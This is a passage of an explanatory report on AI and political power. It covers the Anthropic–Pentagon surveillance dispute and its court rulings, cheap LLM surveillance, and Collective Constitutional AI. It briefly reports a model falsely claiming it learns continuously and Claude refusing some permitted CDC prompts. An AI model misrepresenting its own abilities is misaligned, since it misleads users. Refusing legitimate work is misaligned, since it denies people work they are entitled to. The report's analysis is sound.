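The Oversight Board bases its remedies on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to respect human rights even where local law conflicts with them. It wants AI companies to do the following:

- look for learned political restrictions at every stage, from choosing training data to release, and correct them
- publish how they respond when a government's demands conflict with human rights
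- disclose government requests that affect a model's output
- tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and which country is involved
- document these limits for businesses that build products on the model

The first of these would probably help most, because a company can't disclose a restriction it doesn't know about. A developer could run the same request for dozens of countries before each release and investigate the gaps. The test is cheap, and the results of Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash show that a model can pass. But Gemini 3 Flash also justified violence against the authorities in 46% of its responses to such requests, so a developer would have to remove the political gap without weakening other refusals.

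Notices to users are harder to get right. If a filter or written rule blocks a request, the company can record which one and tell the user. If the model refuses because of a learned tendency, there may be no rule to cite, and the model's own explanation could be false. Disclosing government requests would expose secret pressure on companies in open societies. It would achieve less in China, where the content rules are already public and the government could forbid companies to reveal anything more.

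Social media companies sometimes obey a country's restrictive law by blocking a post only in that country. AI companies could do the same with political criticism. People in Australia could then still get a flyer criticizing the Thai king, although people in Thailand could not.

None of this would remove state media from training data. Blocking official websites would do little, since only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. Developers could instead search for the scripted passages, as Waight and colleagues did, but removing them all could leave a model with much less Chinese text about politics. State outlets often publish for free while independent ones charge, so developers may also have to pay for better journalism in the languages where state media dominate.

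## Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and the US Defense Department

Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Trump administration then labelled the company a risk to national security. In August 2026 one federal court ruled that the label was illegal, but in September another ruled for the government.

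### What models add to surveillance

Security services have long collected more than their analysts could read. Suppose a million people each send 20 messages a day, averaging 15 words, for a total of 300 million words. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading every message would take 2,500 analysts. A small language model that costs ten cents per million tokens could process all the messages for about $40 a day.

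Keyword searches were already cheap, but they miss people who avoid the keywords, and somebody still has to read the results. A language model can recognise a complaint about the police that never mentions them, in any of dozens of languages. It can also link a nickname in a chat, a phone bill and a phone's location history to identify someone and the people they meet, and summarise the findings on one page.

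AI surveillance can do harm even when its results are wrong. People planning violence are rare, so most of the people a model flags will be harmless. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), told a federal appeals court that AI surveillance can also chill speech and lead to discriminatory profiling. The evidence on dialect prejudice makes such profiling plausible, since a model that rates people who write in African American English less favourably might also rate them as more threatening.

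### Accounts that wanted surveillance tools

OpenAI has caught people using ChatGPT to help build such systems. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool that monitors social media. The operators said the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. That October, OpenAI described other accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One user wanted help planning a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted help with a proposal to compare police records with the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

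OpenAI could not confirm that the authorities were using any of these tools. The one it described in February apparently ran on a version of Llama, so the ban took away its makers' programming assistant but did not disable the tool.

A company that runs its own service can at least close such accounts, but it has far less control when the customer is its own government and the model runs on military computers.

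### Two limits in a defence contract

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the background to the case, most of which is undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, though not of people in other countries.

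These limits caused no trouble at first, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after vetting it for 18 months. But in autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions and kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

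In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential.

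Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. The memo called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

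### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI's published terms allowed use for all lawful purposes, and the company said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters. After criticism, it announced an amendment barring intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

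The mention of bought data matters because agencies can often buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. But the word "intentionally" could allow a search aimed at foreigners that also collects Americans' data. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the original deal's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his company's place, but he was right to ask whether the safeguards would stop anything the department had decided was lawful.

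Filters that OpenAI runs itself could in principle do more than a written promise. How much more depends on who sets the filters and whether OpenAI's staff can see enough of the department's work to notice when a series of ordinary requests adds up to mass surveillance.

### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

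Lin's order sets aside the supply chain label under the first law. It also strikes down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no statutory basis, and stops federal agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. The department may still choose any supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Lin ruled mainly on First Amendment grounds. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin held that Amodei's public statements on AI and surveillance were protected even though they arose from contract talks. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. She relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused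 Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. It argued that the refusal alone would have led it to see the same risk. Lin didn't accept this. The limits had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern, and the department went on negotiating after labelling the company a threat. The government had also dropped the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, it argued only that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

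Courts give the government more leeway when it deals with its own contractors. If an agency cancels a contract over something the contractor said, a judge weighs the speech against the agency's needs. Lin held that this test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract by banning Anthropic from every agency and interfering with private deals unrelated to the military. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

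Michael's email is probably the most damaging evidence, since an official who believed that a supplier might sabotage military software was unlikely to be close to signing a new contract with it. The government's best reply was that it would have stopped negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin answered that the government could have planned to make an example of Anthropic and then quietly reach a deal.

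The ruling protects Anthropic's criticism of the government more than it protects the limits themselves. A company that said nothing in public and lost its contract for refusing the same terms would have a much weaker case. In their *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups had argued that the First Amendment also protects a developer's design choices, including its safeguards. Lin left that question open. If a higher court agreed with the groups, governments would find it harder to make companies remove safeguards, but a company like xAI could use the same argument against laws that require safeguards.

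### The ruling in Washington

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to decisions under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

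On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems presented a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found no constitutional violation.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
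| Law | A statute on military and intelligence computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Ruling | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label upheld, 25 September |

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different wording. Lin thought that an adversary who subverts a system must be acting covertly, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The judges in Washington had a broader text and also interpreted it broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the company's motives are irrelevant,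 and a contract that forbids a use can count as a supply chain risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable would qualify. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn a law against espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. Henderson's reading fits the other verbs in the definition better, since "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" both describe hostile acts. But at the hearing in May, the majority had also expressed a concern that doesn't depend on motive. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model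 "a fundamental black box", a description that applies equally to Claude and the models that replaced it.

For now, both rulings apply. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies can still use Claude, as can contractors outside their Pentagon work.

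Both disputes could continue for a long time. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but appeals courts grant few such requests. In San Francisco, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

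### What the contract could enforce

In practice, Anthropic had very little control over what the Defense Department did with Claude, but the government's case against the company depends on the idea that it could veto military decisions.

| What Anthropic can do | Public versions of Claude | Claude on defence systems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use for signs of harm | Yes | No |
| Intervene while someone is using it | Sometimes | No |
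| Cut off access or alter the model | Yes | No |
| Train the model to refuse some requests | Yes | Only before delivery |
| Supply a new version | Yes | Only after the department has tested and approved it |

The defence version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin therefore described the ban on surveillance as "a purely contractual limit". If the department broke the ban, Anthropic would probably find out only from an official, a leak or a journalist. It could then sue for breach of contract, but the government can ask a court to keep secret evidence out of a case.

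Training Claude to refuse would not solve the problem either. Refusals can obstruct a government customer, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 when a commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. But a request to summarise one person's messages looks the same whether that person is the only target or one of a million, and an intelligence agency has legitimate reasons to make it. A model that refused every such request would also refuse work that the contract allowed.

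Anthropic could best enforce its limits by withholding its next model. Models fall behind within months, so losing access to new ones would matter to the department. This also makes the fear of dependence on a supplier more reasonable. The limits could also influence decisions inside the department, where lawyers have to take contract terms seriously and an employee who objected to a surveillance programme could point to a written ban.

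More specifically, Michael complained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. This requirement would be a serious flaw in a system that has to respond to an attack within minutes, but it matters much less for domestic surveillance, which agencies usually plan well in advance.

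### Elected officials, companies and Congress

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued on more practical grounds that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

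The democratic argument is serious. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something most voters want. This argument justifies the department in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from another supplier, a switch Amodei had offered to help with. It is a much weaker justification for punishing the company across the whole government, because the department can replace a supplier that disagrees with it.

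Anthropic's argument concerns the word "lawful". In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The ACLU and other groups told Lin in a brief, summarised by MLex (2026), that US privacy laws "lag decades behind the technology". Americans used to have some protection that no law provided, because there was too much of this data for people to read and analysts cost money. Cheap models remove that protection without changing what is legal, so a promise to stay within the law now guarantees less.

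That is a good reason for new limits, but not for leaving them to suppliers. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the ruling but blamed Congress for failing to pass safeguards, which leaves people dependent on companies' decisions. The events of February support him. Anthropic refused, but OpenAI signed within hours, so the department still got a capable model. If every American company had refused, the department could still have used an open-weight model. A company can also drop its limits when it needs the money or changes its leaders.

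A law could bind an agency no matter which model it used. Congress could regulate both the collection and the analysis of data, for example by requiring a warrant before an agency buys Americans' location data or has a model search it. The agencies would still work in secret, so Congress would also have to let courts or inspectors examine how they used their models, including the prompts and risk scores that Anthropic was never able to see.

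## Rules written with the public: Collective Constitutional AI

A law can bind the agencies that use a model, but developers still choose most of the values they train into it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tested whether ordinary people could choose those values. They had about 1,000 Americans draw up rules for a chatbot and trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares this model with one trained on Anthropic's own rules.

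### Training from written principles

In ordinary RLHF, a model learns values from thousands of raters' choices, which outsiders can't easily inspect. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, puts many of those values in a written list of principles called a constitution. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. It then writes pairs of answers, and for each pair a grader model is given a principle, such as an instruction to choose the more respectful answer, and picks the answer that fits it better. These picks train a reward model, and the rest works like RLHF. Anthropic still used human raters to judge helpfulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the method more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read the principles and argue about them.

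### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited a sample that matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. The team admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted confused and off-topic suggestions. This left 1,002 participants and excluded people who pay no attention to AI, although an employer might still use AI to judge their job applications.

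Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add statements of their own after casting at least 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful suggestions and demands that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

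Polis sorted the participants by how they voted and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement s, the researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants would support it, but its consensus score would be 0.38, below the 0.723 the researchers required to keep a statement. They chose that cut-off because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

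Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the grader. The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

The method favours rules that hardly anyone opposes, such as being friendly, and leaves out many contested ones. Statements that put the common good before individual rights failed because the groups did not agree on them, as did statements that put personal liberty before collective welfare. A statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed because too few people supported it. But the final text also lacks three of the researchers' own suggestions: that a model should support democracy, prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and respect non-Western perspectives.

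### The public's model and the company's

*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains both the public's constitution and Anthropic's own. About half of their ideas overlap. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries.

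Both texts covered conspiracy theories, racism and privacy. Neither dealt specifically with governments that use a model to watch or silence people, though Anthropic's had a principle on freedom of expression and assembly.

The team trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
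| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in Elo points | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

A gap of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer the Anthropic-trained model about 53% of the time. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues call the two models equally harmless, but the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant.

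BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, gives a model a short story and a question that can't be answered from it, such as which of two people, one old and one young, had trouble with a phone. The right response is to say there isn't enough information, and a model scores badly if its guesses follow stereotypes. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, describes the improvement as clear but small. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

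A model can also improve its BBQ score by declining to guess. Declining is correct on this test, but it doesn't show how the model would treat people if it had to rank them. BBQ is also a poor test for dialect prejudice because its questions generally make the groups obvious.

The public's principles didn't measurably change the model's political slant. Both models' answers to opinion surveys were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public's model matched the views of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

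The model trained on the public's rules was more forthcoming about facts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave the evidence that the landings were real, while the other model said it had no view. This example favours the public's rules on misinformation. But when the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, it falsely said that it learned continuously. The public had asked for a model that learns from its mistakes, and the training apparently taught it to claim that it did.

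### What the comparison left open

The false claim also broke the public's principles on truthfulness. The researchers asked people to judge each principle separately, so nobody had decided which should take priority when two conflict. Participants couldn't discuss the principles with one another, and they saw no examples of how a model might apply them.

The team also did not directly measure whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how far a model follows any specific principle. OpenAI has since released a set of test scenarios for comparing its models' behaviour with its own written rules, which could help fill this gap. The team did only one training run per constitution, so some of the differences between the two models could be due to chance.

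Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts. Like human raters, the grader misses dialect prejudice because it compares answers to a single prompt, and adding a principle against discrimination doesn't solve this.

Anthropic adopted one of the public's ideas. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle to Claude's constitution about understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities.

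### Raters from more countries

The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers far more of the world. It records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, along with who the raters were and what they said they wanted from AI. Researchers can use it to see how a model's ranking changes depending on who judges it. But PRISM is a research resource, so developers don't have to act on it.

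OpenAI used a similar approach to check its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

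The 80% may overstate support for the Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which could partly explain its agreement with participants.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some with the help of a model, and sent them to internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

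One of its reasons for caution is convincing. Participants judged single answers, but some harms appear only at scale. A rater could reasonably approve a political message tailored to one voter, since it may look harmless on its own. A campaign that sends a million such messages poses a risk that a survey of individual answers can't measure.

### Manipulation, politics and power in the current rules

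In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it accepts that this makes a model less predictable (Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*). The change makes public participation harder, since people can vote on a one-line rule much more easily than on a long argument.

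The January text forbids Claude to manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. That rule covers Claude's own attempts to influence someone, while Claude should decide whether to help a user write propaganda by weighing benefits and harms more broadly. Claude should by default give balanced information on politics and keep its opinions to itself, but businesses can change some of these defaults. The text also absolutely prohibits helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, quotes a related rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

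OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included red lines against using its models for mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately make answers less objective. It updated the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

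The strength of these commitments depends on the companies. After publishing its red line on mass surveillance, OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal without an explicit ban on domestic surveillance. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it (*Claude's Constitution*). The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that the constitution is a training tool, not a source of legal liability. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, adds that Anthropic doesn't state who must approve amendments.

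Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let a public process bind it. Anthropic consulted more people in 2026 but didn't give them a vote on the constitution. It held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*), and asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI (Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*). The public can send OpenAI feedback on the Spec, but staff from several departments approve the changes.

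### Small samples and outvoted minorities

Each person in the Polis vote saw only some of the statements, so the 38,252 votes come to at most 139 per statement on average, about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 80% of those 49 people agree, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, whereas a thousand people are enough to estimate national opinion to within about three. Many statements near the cut-off could therefore have passed or failed by chance. More participants would fix this, and the researchers could also have asked everyone to vote again on the closest cases.

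A national sample is harder to defend for a product that people use worldwide. A developer could survey each country separately, but people whose government punishes criticism may not feel free to say that a chatbot should criticise it.

A majority may also endorse a prejudice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers this objection, since it protects a minority large and distinctive enough for Polis to identify as a group. Smaller minorities get less protection. Black Americans make up about 14% of the US population. If they were spread evenly across both opinion groups and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and pass. The collective process is still better than training that turns a majority preference into near-unanimity, because outsiders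 can read the offending principle and challenge it.

The usual remedy in a democracy is to protect some rights from being overturned by an ordinary vote. A developer could likewise set rules against discrimination, persecution and mass surveillance that the public can't change, and let the public decide the rest. Someone would still have to choose which rights to protect. The Integrity Institute recommends drawing on established human rights principles, which would at least give the company less freedom to invent its own. But these principles would settle few details, because people who agree that discrimination is wrong still disagree about how to measure it.

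### Control over the result, and its cost

Anthropic and its partner chose the participants, the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording. By merging similar statements, they also reduced the weight of ideas that many people had suggested independently. Anthropic debated this choice and was unsure it was right. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that Anthropic's constitutional language risks obscuring who has the power to shape a model and who answers for it. Calling a text public could also obscure this if the company can ignore the text.

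Both companies published their data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis with another cut-off or look for ideas that were dropped. This is useful, but it doesn't give the participants any power. A company could go further by promising in advance to adopt every proposal that passes an agreed threshold, or to publish its reasons for refusing. An outside body could also run the vote and write the final text.

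Cost is a weak objection to asking the public. Huang and colleagues paid their raters at least $15.50 an hour, and at that rate an hour from each of 1,000 people costs $15,500. Training the model is more expensive, and it is also difficult. Anthropic doubted that the team could have managed without close help from the people who invented the method, and an early version was so cautious that it answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. But a developer that trains its models on written principles has to solve these problems no matter who writes the principles.

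### Adjustable models

People don't have to agree on every rule if they can adjust a model to suit themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec has a few hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

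This works well for choices that mainly affect the user, such as tone or how readily a model gives an opinion, but badly when someone else bears the consequences. An employer who adjusts a hiring tool changes how it treats applicants, and a propagandist who adjusts a persona changes what other people read. The applicants and readers can't adjust the model themselves, so the rules that protect them have to be fixed.
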